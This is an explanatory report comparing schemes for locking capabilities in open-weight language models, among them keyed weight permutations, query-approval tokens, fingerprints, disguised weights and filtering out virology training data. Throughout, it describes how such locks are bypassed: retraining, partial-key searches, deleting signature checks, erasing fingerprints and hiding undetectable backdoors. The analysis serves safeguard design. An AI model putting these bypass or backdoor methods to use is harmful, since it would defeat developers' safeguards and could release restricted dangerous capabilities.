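Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which collect information from earlier words, and neurons, which react to patterns in the layer's input and add to its output. Attention heads have the same shape in every layer, as do neurons, so a program can swap two heads or two neurons without changing anything else. A TLM key is a list of these swaps. The key for a model with 180 million parameters lists 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps.

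A toy model with four units shows how this works. Units A and B are in the first layer, with weights of 1 and 2. Units C and D are in the second, with weights of 3 and 4. Each unit multiplies the number it receives by its weight, and the layer adds up the results and passes on the sum. If the input is 1, the public model gives

(1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21

Suppose the key is "swap B and C". The keyed model then gives

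(1 + 3) × (2 + 4) = 24

The same four weights now compute a different function. Applying the key again returns B and C to their original positions. McGill-NLP later released a model, *TLM-70M*, whose description confirms that undoing the swaps restores the public model exactly.

The swaps have to be between different layers. Swapping A and B would still give (2 + 1) × (3 + 4) = 21, because a layer's sum does not depend on the order of its units. In *Secret Coordinates*, Choi proposes using changes like this, which leave a model's output the same, to hide which neurons to edit for a given purpose, so that someone with the key could adapt the model more efficiently than someone without it. Full fine-tuning and large enough LoRA adapters still work on such a model, so this would not stop an opponent who wants virology answers.

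Now suppose the developer wants the keyed toy model to give 72 while the public one still gives 21, and may change only B and C. Setting B to 0 and C to 17 does it:

public: (1 + 0) × (17 + 4) = 21

keyed: (1 + 17) × (0 + 4) = 72

The public model gives the same answers as before, but someone who reads the file can see the weight of 17 and might guess that C is part of a key.

### Training both arrangements

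A developer can't add this kind of key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5 percent of the units in Qwen3 8B, its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 74.7 to 50.8 percent. So they choose the key first and train both arrangements from the beginning.

In this first stage, the training program runs ordinary text through the public arrangement and the keyed one and measures the error of each, L_pub and L_key. It then adjusts the weights as follows:

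- units that the key moves: gradient of L_key
- all other weights: ½ × gradient of L_pub + ½ × gradient of L_key

The units in the key learn to work only in their swapped positions. In the public arrangement they are in the wrong places, and the rest of the network learns to predict text well despite them. At the end of this stage, the file contains two similar models of English, neither with any private abilities.

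The second stage teaches the keyed model the private material. The program changes only the units in the key and freezes everything else. Because those units are also part of the public model, changing them could alter its answers. The program limits this by reducing

loss = L_priv + β · KL(p₀ ‖ p) + λ · |θ_S|²

L_priv is the keyed model's error on the private data. The public model's predictions on ordinary text are p₀ before this stage and p now. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀. If the public model gave two words probabilities of 50 percent each and now gives them 60 and 40, the divergence is 0.02. If it now gives them 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.51. The last term discourages large weights in the keyed units, θ_S. In most of the experiments, β was 0.1 and λ was 0.01. A smaller β let the keyed model learn more, but the public model drifted further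 from its earlier behavior.

The lock covers only what the developer adds in the second stage of training. Both models learn from the same data in the first stage, so if it includes virology textbooks, the public model learns from them too. A developer who wants to lock away virology knowledge would have to filter the subject out of that data before using a TLM.

### What the keyed models learned

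El Feghali and colleagues trained two TLMs on English web text, one with 180 million parameters and one with 650 million. Training the larger one took three and a half days on eight H100 chips. The team then gave these models three kinds of private training.

The first was Spanish. The keyed models became much better at predicting Spanish text, while the public ones hardly changed. Given the words "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), the keyed 650M model continued the sentence in fluent Spanish, describing the capital as one of the cities in the province of Madrid. The public model produced repeated fragments. The results for Portuguese were similar.

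For the second test, the researchers trained the 650M model on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. When asked to describe the winning play of a championship game, the keyed model wrote a short, coherent commentary, while the public model kept repeating that the pass was a touchdown pass.

In the third, the 180M model memorized biographies of 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. The keyed model learned to recall them perfectly, while the public model's score stayed at zero.

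Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computing needed for the first stage. Training the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps cut the extra computing to 5 percent, and the keyed model was still nearly as good at Spanish after private training. The public model also needed about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error. Together, these figures suggest a public model of equal quality would take roughly 11 percent more computing to train, at least at this small size.

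Key holders lost little in the Spanish test. The keyed 180M model ended with about the same error as an ordinary model with the same share of its weights fine-tuned. The researchers did not compare it with a fully fine-tuned model, which a laboratory might otherwise expect to get.

### Is a small key an advantage?

A LoRA adapter learned Spanish about as well as the keyed TLM, with 1 percent as many parameters as the model. El Feghali and colleagues therefore compare the size of such an adapter with the size a key would have in its most compact form. The key files they use are larger.

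| Parameters in the model | LoRA adapter | Smallest possible key |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MB | 6 KB |
| 650 million | 12 MB | 13 KB |
| 100 billion | 2 GB | 272 KB |
| 200 billion | 4 GB | 552 KB |

The difference could matter to a company that serves many levels of access from the same machines, since switching between arrangements is quick (applying a key to a 30-billion-parameter model took 41 milliseconds). It matters much less to the virology developer, because a laboratory that has downloaded a 200-billion-parameter model, about 400 GB at two bytes per weight, can easily download another 4 GB. Sending a separate adapter would also keep the private training out of the public file.

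El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding adapter weights goes against open science and prevents outside research on how the private capabilities work. A TLM only partly solves this problem. Outsiders have all the weights, but without the key they can't run the private arrangement to study it.

### Several tiers

A developer may want to grant different levels of access. El Feghali and colleagues built a 180M-parameter model with three keys, each moving a different 5 percent of the units. They taught it German with the first key, then Turkish with the first two, then Spanish with all three. An added penalty kept the model from losing the earlier languages as it learned new ones. The public model's error on ordinary text changed by less than 0.005, equivalent to a change of about half a percent in the probability it gives the correct next token.

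These tiers are cumulative, so someone with Spanish also has German and Turkish. A developer could therefore give some laboratories basic virology and others advanced virology as well, but could not give some key holders only virology and others only computer security, because one group would have to get both. A leak by someone in the top tier would also expose all the tiers below it.

### Attacks on the biographies

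To test the lock, El Feghali and colleagues tried to extract the 400 biographies without the full key. The biographies contain exact facts, so a leak is easy to detect.

In the first attack, the opponent has half of the biographies and wants the rest. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights in the public arrangement on 200 biographies and tested the model on the other 200. They did the same with two models that had not been trained on any of the biographies, an ordinary one and a TLM before its private training. All three learned the first 200 at similar speeds, within a few passes through the data. None recalled any of the other 200, even after 100 passes.

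The second attack used part of the key. The researchers applied random selections of the correct swaps, from 5 to 100 percent of them, and averaged the results of 100 selections at each percentage. Recall stayed near zero until the opponent had more than 90 percent of the key, then rose steeply.

The third attack looked for the units in the key by the size of their weights. As in the toy model, private training left a trace: neurons in the key tended to have smaller weights than others. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew how many units to look for, and they marked that number of units, choosing those with the smallest weights. About 54 percent of the marked units were in the key, compared with about 5 percent for a random selection.

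An opponent who finds these units must also work out which ones to swap with each other. Even someone who knew all 1,756 neurons in the 180M model's key would face more than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to pair them. By comparison, SudoLM's keys have about 2¹⁵⁰ possibilities, which is already too many to guess.

Any opponent could guide the search, however, by scoring each candidate key on how well the model predicts a page of English. The keyed arrangement was trained to predict ordinary text well, while a random rearrangement damages the model. Someone with half of the biographies could score keys on those too. If adding a correct swap usually improved the score slightly, a program could build the key one swap at a time.

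The test with partial keys does not rule this out. It measured how often the model recalled the right words, which can stay at zero while the probability of those words rises. Units in the key might also reveal where they belong, because they were trained to work in a different layer from the one they occupy in the public file. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a lot of computing power could try a structured search, study the activations, or combine clues in the weights with knowledge of the task. They tried none of these attacks and give no cryptographic proof that the lock is secure.

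### Facts and skills

El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result with password-locked models, which a modest amount of private data can unlock. But their experiments tested facts about invented people, while the password-locked experiments tested skills such as programming. Knowing that one invented person is a doctor who likes swimming reveals nothing about another person's salary, whereas a model that learns to write one good program uses many of the abilities it needs to write the next.

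The biographies still test whether a single learned switch hides all 400, because training on half of them could turn off such a switch and release the rest. Kaleem found an effect of this kind with suppressed birthplaces, but El Feghali and colleagues did not find one with the TLM's biographies. However, they counted only exact answers, while Kaleem looked for small improvements, so they could have missed a weak effect.

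They also did not run a password-locked model through the same test. If that model had leaked and the TLM had not, the result would have been strong evidence for the new design. As it is, some of the difference from earlier results may come from the choice of biographies rather than the type of lock.

For the 200 biographies that the opponent already had, the experiment compares the effort of bypassing the key with the effort of relearning the material. The TLM learned the biographies no faster than models that had never seen them, so its hidden copy gave the opponent no obvious head start. There is no such comparison for Spanish or for following instructions, which are closer to the skills a developer might want to lock.

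A researcher could easily test whether the public file leaks part of a keyed skill. They could fine-tune three models on Spanish without a key: a TLM whose keyed arrangement has been trained on Spanish, a TLM before its Spanish training, and an ordinary model. If the first needed much less text than the others to reach the same error, the file would be leaking part of the skill. The original Spanish training of the 180M model took two and a half hours on eight chips, so the test would need little compute.

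Either result is plausible. Private training changes only the units in the key, and the public network has learned to work around them, so an opponent's training might make little use of them. But a neuron that has learned to recognize Spanish verb endings is still in the file, even if in the wrong layer. Fine-tuning might connect it to the rest of the public model with less data than training a new neuron would take.

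Advanced virology involves both facts and skills. An exact measurement from an unpublished experiment is much like an invented salary, because the opponent can't work it out from other measurements. The ability to plan an experiment is more like programming, and tests of TLMs have not yet shown how well a key would protect that ability.

The models are small, so the results are harder to apply to powerful ones. El Feghali and colleagues warn that public and keyed abilities may interfere differently in larger models, or leak in new ways. No other group seems to have published a replication or a new attack. McGill-NLP has since released eight TLMs, from 20 to 650 million parameters, which should make outside tests easier. The TLM-70M model comes with its key, and its description lists only public web text as training data, so an outsider would have to train it on private information before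 trying to extract that information.

### Keys that fill in missing weights

AdaLoc, the method in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and sets the weights of the top 5 percent to zero in the locked file. Its weight key contains the original values and their positions. An attacker can see where the zeros are, so only the values are secret.

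This makes the whole model useless without the key. The accuracy of an image classifier with 100 categories fell from 81.4 percent to 1.2 percent, about the level of guessing. AdaLoc therefore leaves the public without a general assistant, as a key prompt does. Its key is also much larger than a TLM's. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a key made of 5 percent of the weights would take up about 800 MB.

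The main advantage of AdaLoc is that key holders can adapt the model without breaking the lock, because they fine-tune only the weights in the key. In one test, the researchers locked a classifier trained on handwritten digits and then adapted it to other images. Without the key, the adapted model did no better than guessing under AdaLoc, but reached 76 to 93 percent accuracy under three earlier kinds of weight key.

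They also attacked the lock by fine-tuning the model with up to 20 percent of the original type of data. The table shows the best accuracy the attacks achieved.

| Images | With the key | After the attack, without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 categories | 92.6% | 28.3% |
| Objects, 10 categories | 91.3% | 26.6% |
| Objects, 100 categories | 88.9% | 6.1% |

These figures show that the locked file is a poor starting point, but they don't show how hard it would be to get an equally good classifier elsewhere. The study's image models began with pretrained weights that anyone can download, and an opponent with thousands of labeled images could fine-tune those instead. AdaLoc's tests covered only models that classify images or text, not models that generate text.

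*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* rearranges activations rather than weights. The developer first fine-tunes a model to answer when the prompt contains a key and to print a block message otherwise. A piece of code then acts on the model's final activations, just before they are turned into words. Without the key, the code reorders the activations, flips some of their signs and reflects them, which makes the output meaningless. With the right key, it applies the inverse operation.

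The tests used two models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and only about 20 examples for each measure of performance. The models gave useful answers to at least 91 percent of prompts with the right key and at most 10 percent with a wrong one. The code slowed the models by about 40 percent. On school math problems, the 3B model scored 67 percent with the key, compared with 94 percent for the original, though the sample was too small to estimate the true loss well.

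K-OTG works only if nobody can remove that code, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without it. The only protection left is then the block message the model was fine-tuned to give, and the study did not test whether retraining could remove it. The study is therefore much weaker evidence for a lock in published weights than the TLM experiments, which gave the attacker the whole model.

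### One key for every laboratory

As with SudoLM, everyone with access to a given tier of a TLM uses the same key, so a leaked key would not show which laboratory was responsible. A key holder could also apply the key and upload the rearranged weights, which other people could then use without a key. The source of that leak would be just as hard to trace.

The developer could try to mark each laboratory's copy of the key by adding a few swaps within a single layer, since these don't affect the model's answers. A careless leaker might leave the mark in, but anyone who understood the method could delete those swaps and keep the rest of the key.

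Replacing a leaked TLM key would be very expensive because the developer would have to train a new model from the start. The developer chooses the key before training begins and trains the model to work with it throughout the first stage. SudoLM's developer would only have to repeat the fine-tuning. Even with a new TLM model, a laboratory that had the old key could still use it to unlock the current one. El Feghali and colleagues say that real use would require careful key management, but their design has no way to revoke a key.

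Encryption lets developers issue keys more selectively. In *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025), the developer encrypts the neurons that matter for each task and publishes a single file. Each user's key reflects their attributes, such as being a hospital with a license, and decrypts only the neurons that the access policy allows. The software removes the neurons that remain encrypted so that they do not disrupt the rest. In the paper's tests, accuracy on forbidden tasks stayed below 25 percent, while accuracy on permitted tasks fell by less than 2 percent.

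Wang and colleagues also prove that users can't combine their keys to unlock a task that none of them is allowed to use. A developer can grant a new permission by sending a few bytes, without changing the published file. Revoking a permission is harder, because a laboratory that has decrypted the virology neurons can save and publish them without revealing its key.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* suggests storing AdaLoc's key in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that other software cannot read. This would make it harder for a laboratory to copy the key, as long as the hardware is secure. The paper leaves revocation and the replacement of leaked keys to future work. A laboratory can keep copies of unlocked weights, so ending its access would require a model that cannot run without fresh permission.

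## Permission for every query: the OML proposal

In *OML* (short for "Open-access, Monetizable, and Loyal"), Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) propose a model that users would run on their own computers. It would answer a query well only if the model's owner had approved that particular query.

Suppose a laboratory wants to ask the virology model about a mutation. Its software computes a digest of the question, a short string that depends on every letter of the question but doesn't reveal it, and sends the digest to the owner. The owner checks the laboratory's account, makes a token from the digest with a secret key that never leaves the owner's server, and returns the token. The laboratory then gives its local model both the question and the token, and gets a good answer. If the token is missing or was made for a different question, the answer is poor.

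The token is in effect a prompt key for a single question, so a leaked one is almost useless. The owner can end a laboratory's access by refusing to issue more tokens, but the laboratory has to contact the owner before every question. An owner who sees only digests can't tell whether a question is dangerous, and can limit only who asks and how often. If the owner read the questions to screen them, the laboratory would lose the privacy it wanted from a local model.

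The researchers have a commercial interest in the idea. They work at Princeton, the University of Washington, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Sentient Foundation. The proposal began as the research whitepaper of Sentient, a startup that combines AI with cryptocurrency, according to Cheng's (2025) slides for a talk also called *OML*. The whitepaper, *OML* by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, describes a blockchain system through which model builders could collect payment when others use their models.

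In Cheng's slides, "open" means open access rather than open weights. Anyone can download and run the model, but users may be unable to read or change what is inside, as with most commercial software.

### What a secure version must withstand

Let M be the original model, x a question and h(x) its digest. The owner uses a secret key k and a token-making function σ to produce the token p_x = σ(h(x), k). The published model, M_oml, takes a question and a token. If d measures the distance between two answers and T the computing needed, the published model must meet three conditions:

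- with the right token, d(M_oml(x, p_x), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility;
- with any invalid token p, d(M_oml(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility;
- T(M_oml, (x, p_x)) ≤ (1 + ε_overhead) · T(M, x).

For example, if distances run from 0 to 1, an owner might allow authorized answers to differ from the original by up to 0.02, require unauthorized answers to differ by more than 0.5, and accept 10 percent more computing.

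These conditions describe a model that nobody has tampered with. Cheng and colleagues define security using two games played by an opponent who has the whole published file, can alter it at will and can obtain valid tokens for N questions.

In the extraction game, the opponent builds a model that needs no tokens. A referee draws a new question, and the opponent wins if this model's answer is within ε_utility of the original model's. In the forgery game, the opponent sees a new question and must invent a token that makes the published model answer it well. A scheme is secure if no opponent with a given amount of computing time and N tokens can win either game with more than a small, stated probability.

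Cheng and colleagues want it to be as hard to remove the check as to retrain the model from scratch, which is close to Google DeepMind's gold standard for suppressing a capability. But the extraction game draws its questions from everything people might ask, so an opponent who recovered only the virology skill they wanted would usually lose the game. The virology developer would need a version of the game with only virology questions.

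### A check that anyone can delete

The simplest design uses a digital signature. The owner has a secret signing key, and everyone else has a matching public key. Only someone with the signing key can sign a digest, but anyone with the public key can verify the signature. The published program is then:

M_oml(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid signature of h(x), and no answer otherwise

An opponent can't forge a token without breaking the signature scheme, but can win the extraction game immediately. The file contains M itself behind a yes-or-no test, and the opponent can delete the test, just as users deleted Stable Diffusion's image filter. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the test and the model must be so entangled that removing the test destroys the model.

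Experiments by Kaneko suggest that fine-tuning can't entangle them when tokens are hard to forge, even though a trained lock has no single line to delete. Kaneko trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to recognize certain lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

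Trained on 10,000 triggers, the models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy. The same models trained by an outsider on as many labeled lists did about as well, at 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than chance, although the first set had memorized most of its training lists.

OML needs a rule for valid tokens that outsiders can't learn from the tokens they have bought, but if they can't learn it from examples, neither can the model. Cheng's slides describe the same problem: a model can't be trained to check all-or-nothing tokens, while opponents can counterfeit tokens that vary smoothly.

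Kaneko's argument doesn't apply if the owner writes the check directly into the weights. Kaneko cites work that does this with cryptographic calculations in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But an attacker may find it easier to locate and remove a part built separately.

### What the theorems establish

Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an opponent with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens. If the number of possible questions is finite, this opponent can ask every one and store the answers in a table. Otherwise, the opponent can collect answers to random questions and fit a new model to them, whose error shrinks toward zero as the number of answers grows. Both attacks work however the lock is designed, so the owner has to rely on opponents having limited computing power and must limit the number of tokens.

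Cheng and colleagues also argue that a secure scheme exists if indistinguishability obfuscation does. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody with a feasible amount of computing can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. The proposed scheme takes the simple signature check, makes it return noise when a token is invalid, and obfuscates the whole program. Cheng and colleagues assume that such an obfuscator exists for programs as complex as the model and that nobody can forge the signatures.

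The forgery argument is straightforward, because a working token for a new question would be a forged signature. The extraction argument has a gap. Cheng and colleagues reason that an attack that removes the check would also have to work on an equivalent program whose check and model are inseparable, which they treat as a contradiction. But this assumes that such a program exists. An attack that worked on both programs wouldn't help anyone tell them apart, so it wouldn't violate the obfuscator's definition. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered the same tool for hiding a backdoor from people who can read the weights, and found its guarantees too weak.

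Indistinguishability obfuscation is also far from practical for large models. Cheng and colleagues report severe problems with its speed and scale, and use it only to show what might be possible. They expect a full version of OML to take years of research, and compare this to the decades spent developing practical ways to compute on encrypted data.

Another theorem concerns the answers that an owner has authorized. An opponent can copy the model to within an average squared error of ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after collecting

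N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers to random questions. Here d measures the complexity of the family of models the opponent chooses from, and C is a constant. Suppose that C · (d + log(1/δ)) is 1,000. For an error of 0.1, the opponent needs 1,000/0.01 = 100,000 answers. For an error of 0.05, the number is 1,000/0.0025 = 400,000. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers. For models that only answer yes or no, it takes roughly twice as many.

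The theorem assumes that the family includes the original model and that the opponent can find the best fit within it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner must keep the number of authorized answers below a limit of this form. But the formula gives a number of answers sufficient to copy the model, and a cleverer opponent might need far fewer. For a large language model, d is so big that the limit would hardly restrict anyone, a point Kaneko makes about a similar formula.

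The calculation also leaves out the published model file, which an attacker has in addition to the questions and answers. If the file still contains the skill, the attacker can use each authorized answer as a correct example for retraining. One such example was often enough to unlock the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues.

### Obfuscation, hardware and encryption

Since ideal obfuscation isn't available, Cheng and colleagues compare several practical substitutes. The table summarizes their ratings.

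| Method | When it acts | Protection against someone with the file | Extra computing | Can users read the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software obfuscation | Before an answer | Weak | Almost none | No |
| Secure hardware | Before an answer | Strong, if the hardware is sound | Moderate | No |
| Encrypted computation | Before an answer | Strong | Very high | No |
| Fingerprints | After a violation | Partial | Almost none | Yes |

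Ordinary software obfuscation makes a program hard to follow but offers no mathematical guarantee. One method alters max(z, 0), a function many networks use to turn negative numbers into zero. The owner can replace it with max(z, 1 − v), where v is 1 if the token is valid and 0 if it isn't. With a valid token the function works as before, but with an invalid one it turns every number below 1 into 1, and the errors spread through the network. An opponent who understands the method can set v to 1 everywhere. The owner can scramble the code to hide the change, but Cheng and colleagues concede that a dedicated team will eventually break such protection.

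With secure hardware, the owner publishes encrypted weights that only a protected part of the user's processor can decrypt. The processor verifies the token before running the model, and can prove to the owner that nobody has altered the program. This suits the virology laboratories quite well, because their data stay in the building and the owner can still cut off their access. But they need compatible machines, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have found flaws in such hardware. If a flaw exposed the decrypted weights, an opponent could copy them and run the model without a token.

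Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user runs a model with encrypted weights and gets an encrypted answer, which the owner decrypts only if the user has permission. The method's security depends on standard cryptographic assumptions rather than on trust in a chip. But Cheng and colleagues estimate that it often makes computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. A query that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. The owner also sees each answer while decrypting it, which a laboratory with confidential data might not accept.

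An owner could combine these methods, protecting a small part of the model with hardware or encryption and obfuscating the rest. An opponent who got through the obfuscation would still have to relearn the protected part from authorized answers, at a cost of

price per query × number of queries + cost of training

At one cent each, 400,000 answers would cost $4,000. The owner can raise the price, but honest laboratories would have to pay it too. Cheng and colleagues call this cost a provable minimum, however clever the opponent. That claim is too strong, because the number of queries comes from general learning theory, and a particular model may be easier to copy than the theory's worst case.

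### Taylor Unswift: disguised weights

Instead of adding a check, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, disguise some of the weights. Part of a language model takes a number z, adds a stored number b, applies a fixed curve f and multiplies the result by a weight w. Near a chosen point z₀, a Taylor series gives almost the same result as a sum of powers:

w · f(z + b) ≈ θ₀ + θ₁(z − z₀) + θ₂(z − z₀)² + …

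Here θ₁ = w · f′(z₀ + b) and θ₂ = w · f″(z₀ + b)/2, where f′ is the slope of the curve and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The developer publishes z₀ and the θ values but withholds w and b. Adding terms makes the result more accurate but slows the model. Llama 3 8B kept its average test score of 44 percent while running 4.3 times slower. Mistral 7B came within 0.1 points of its original score but took 8.7 times as long to run.

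Wang and colleagues intend the delay to discourage large-scale use without permission. Anyone can try the slow model on private data. Users who get permission receive the real weights and need no further tokens.

To test the disguise, the researchers replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to restore the model by fine-tuning. Mistral's average score after this attack was 8 percent, compared with 46 percent for the original. But a real opponent would be unlikely to discard the θ values. Dividing θ₂ by θ₁ cancels w and leaves an equation with b as the only unknown. The curve f and the point z₀ are public, so an opponent should be able to solve for b, using another term if there is more than one solution, and then calculate w. The paper reports no test of this attack.

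Even a perfect disguise wouldn't help the virology developer, because the slow model gives the same answers as the fast one, and someone with harmful plans can wait a few extra seconds.

### OML 1.0: catching unlicensed hosts

OML 1.0, the version of OML that Cheng and colleagues have built, is meant to catch companies that offer a model to the public without paying for all its use. Each company, or host, signs a license, deposits money as collateral and promises to get the owner's permission for every customer's query. The weights are readable and work without tokens, so OML 1.0 doesn't block any answers.

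To check that hosts keep this promise, the owner fine-tunes the model to give particular answers to secret questions. These question-answer pairs are called fingerprints. To make one, the researchers asked a language model to write a paragraph beginning with a random word, used the paragraph's first 16 tokens as the secret question, and chose another random word as the answer. Investigators pose as customers and send secret questions to the host's service. If the service gives the secret answer and the owner has no record of a permission request, the host has broken the license and can lose its collateral. According to the whitepaper by Cheng and colleagues, every copy of the model has its own fingerprints, so the answer also identifies the host that received that copy.

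A host that requests permission for a share α of its queries escapes detection in n independent tests with probability αⁿ. If it requests permission for 98.6 percent of them and the owner makes 1,024 tests, its chance of escaping detection is less than one in a million. The owner can use each fingerprint only once, because the host may recognize the question afterward and block it.

Cheng and colleagues tested how many fingerprints a model can hold and found that Mistral 7B kept nearly all of its ability with up to 1,024. They then fine-tuned fingerprinted models on 50,000 ordinary instructions, as a host might do to improve its service.

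| Fingerprints added | Fingerprints left after fine-tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

With 712 working fingerprints, the host in the example would still have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping. But the fine-tuning in this test was not meant to erase the fingerprints, so a host trying to erase them might remove more. By 2025, models could hold many more fingerprints. Cheng reports 24,576 in Llama 3.1 8B without a loss of ability.

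A host can also disrupt fingerprints by adding instructions to each customer's question. Across ten such instructions, including one to talk like a pirate, an average of 47 percent of the fingerprints in an instruction-tuned Mistral model still worked. With an instruction to ignore anything not about food, 4 percent did. When the researchers included other instructions of this kind in the fingerprint training, the average rose to 98 percent. The instruction-tuned model lost no ability from this training, but the base model lost some.

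Several hosts could compare their copies and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, which would hide fingerprints that exist in only one copy. The owner can counter this by putting each fingerprint in many copies. Suppose that two hosts are cheating together, and the owner has divided all copies into groups A, B and C. For each group, the owner puts a different fingerprint in every copy outside that group. If the cheaters' copies are in A and B, both contain the fingerprint missing from C. The two copies agree on its answer, so the cheaters' service gives that answer, and the owner can rule out group C. Repeating this with new groupings eventually identifies the cheaters. The method can fail if they use a less predictable strategy than refusing or taking a majority vote, and defending against every strategy takes an impractical number of fingerprints.

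### What detection cannot prevent

Fingerprints could help a developer enforce a commercial license. If a leaked copy turned up in a public service, they could also show which vetted laboratory leaked it.

They do nothing about private misuse. Investigators can query only a service they can reach, and someone who runs the virology model at home offers no service. A stranger who got the file from someone else has deposited no collateral. Even when the system works, it acts only after the model has answered, which Cheng and colleagues call "next-day security". That may be good enough for dealing with an unpaid bill, but not for keeping a dangerous virology procedure from a user.

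The weaknesses of OML 1.0 listed in Cheng's slides include private use and the owner's inability to revoke access once a host has the weights. OML 1.0 therefore gives up the power to end access, which was the main attraction of requiring permission for every query. The paper also acknowledges that this version does not provide loyalty, the owner's power to block harmful uses in advance. To add it, the researchers suggest safeguards such as TAR, which failed in outside tests.

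### Hiding a trigger does not stop retraining

Fingerprints are backdoors with a legitimate use, so a host might look for them with security researchers' methods for finding triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some triggers are impossible to find with any feasible amount of computing. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company secretly builds in a way to get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

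One of their constructions works with any model by running a digital signature check beside it. The check takes over the output only when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs will never find one on which the altered model behaves differently. Seeing many signed inputs doesn't help them sign a new one, and OML's tokens must have the same property. But someone who reads the weights may notice the check.

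Their other construction hides the backdoor even from people with the weights and the training data. The company trains the model normally but secretly manipulates the random numbers that training starts from. Detecting this is as hard as solving mathematical problems that modern cryptography relies on. The proof covers simple networks with one hidden layer, not language models. The company activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the pattern and reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a trigger can be both undetectable in the weights and impossible to copy.

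A developer could use such methods to make a prompt key much harder to find. But retraining opened the password locks without the key, so hiding the key better would not have prevented this. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) presents methods for removing backdoors without detecting them, so removing a backdoor doesn't require finding its trigger either.

Goldwasser and colleagues have one result that seems to protect a lock from retraining. They prove that any network in their setting can be rebuilt so that gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. The rebuilt network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the other two still form a majority and the output stays the same. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change to it would improve the output,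 so it leaves the rebuilt network as it is.

This would stop someone who ran a standard training program without looking at the model. An opponent who examined the file would see the three copies and the vote. They could delete two copies, replace the all-or-nothing steps in the third with smooth ones, and train it as usual.

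## Leaving the capability out: filtered data and separate modules

Retraining opens a lock because the published file already contains the capability. A developer can avoid this weakness by leaving the capability out. The virology developer would remove virology from the training data, publish the resulting model, and send the vetted laboratories a separate module that supplies the missing capability.

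In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute says the two most important techniques for open-weight models are selecting the training data and having auditors with full access test the model. The institute is not a neutral judge of filtering, since its researchers helped run the main experiment on it.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

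In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some models on all of the text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the restricted subject, and a program searched the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of the training documents passed this search. The rest could go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Both stages together took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model.

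The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and included a lot of harmless text. The classifier also flagged harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when it caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

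O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models matched the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, and did no better than chance on threat-related questions when they could not compare the possible answers. But the test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the restricted material, so the result doesn't show whether a medical student with an ordinary question about viruses would get a worse answer.

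### What the filtered models withstood

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, the technique Hofstätter and colleagues used to harden password locks, but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

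A filtered model has to learn the subject much as any other model would, so its bypass cost should be close to the relearning cost, but that cost can be low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these attacks took about ten hours on an H200 chip, or around $50.

Attack data may cost far more than the chips. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from a research collection that cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. They think good data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, but nobody has measured how much an attacker could save by using worse data.

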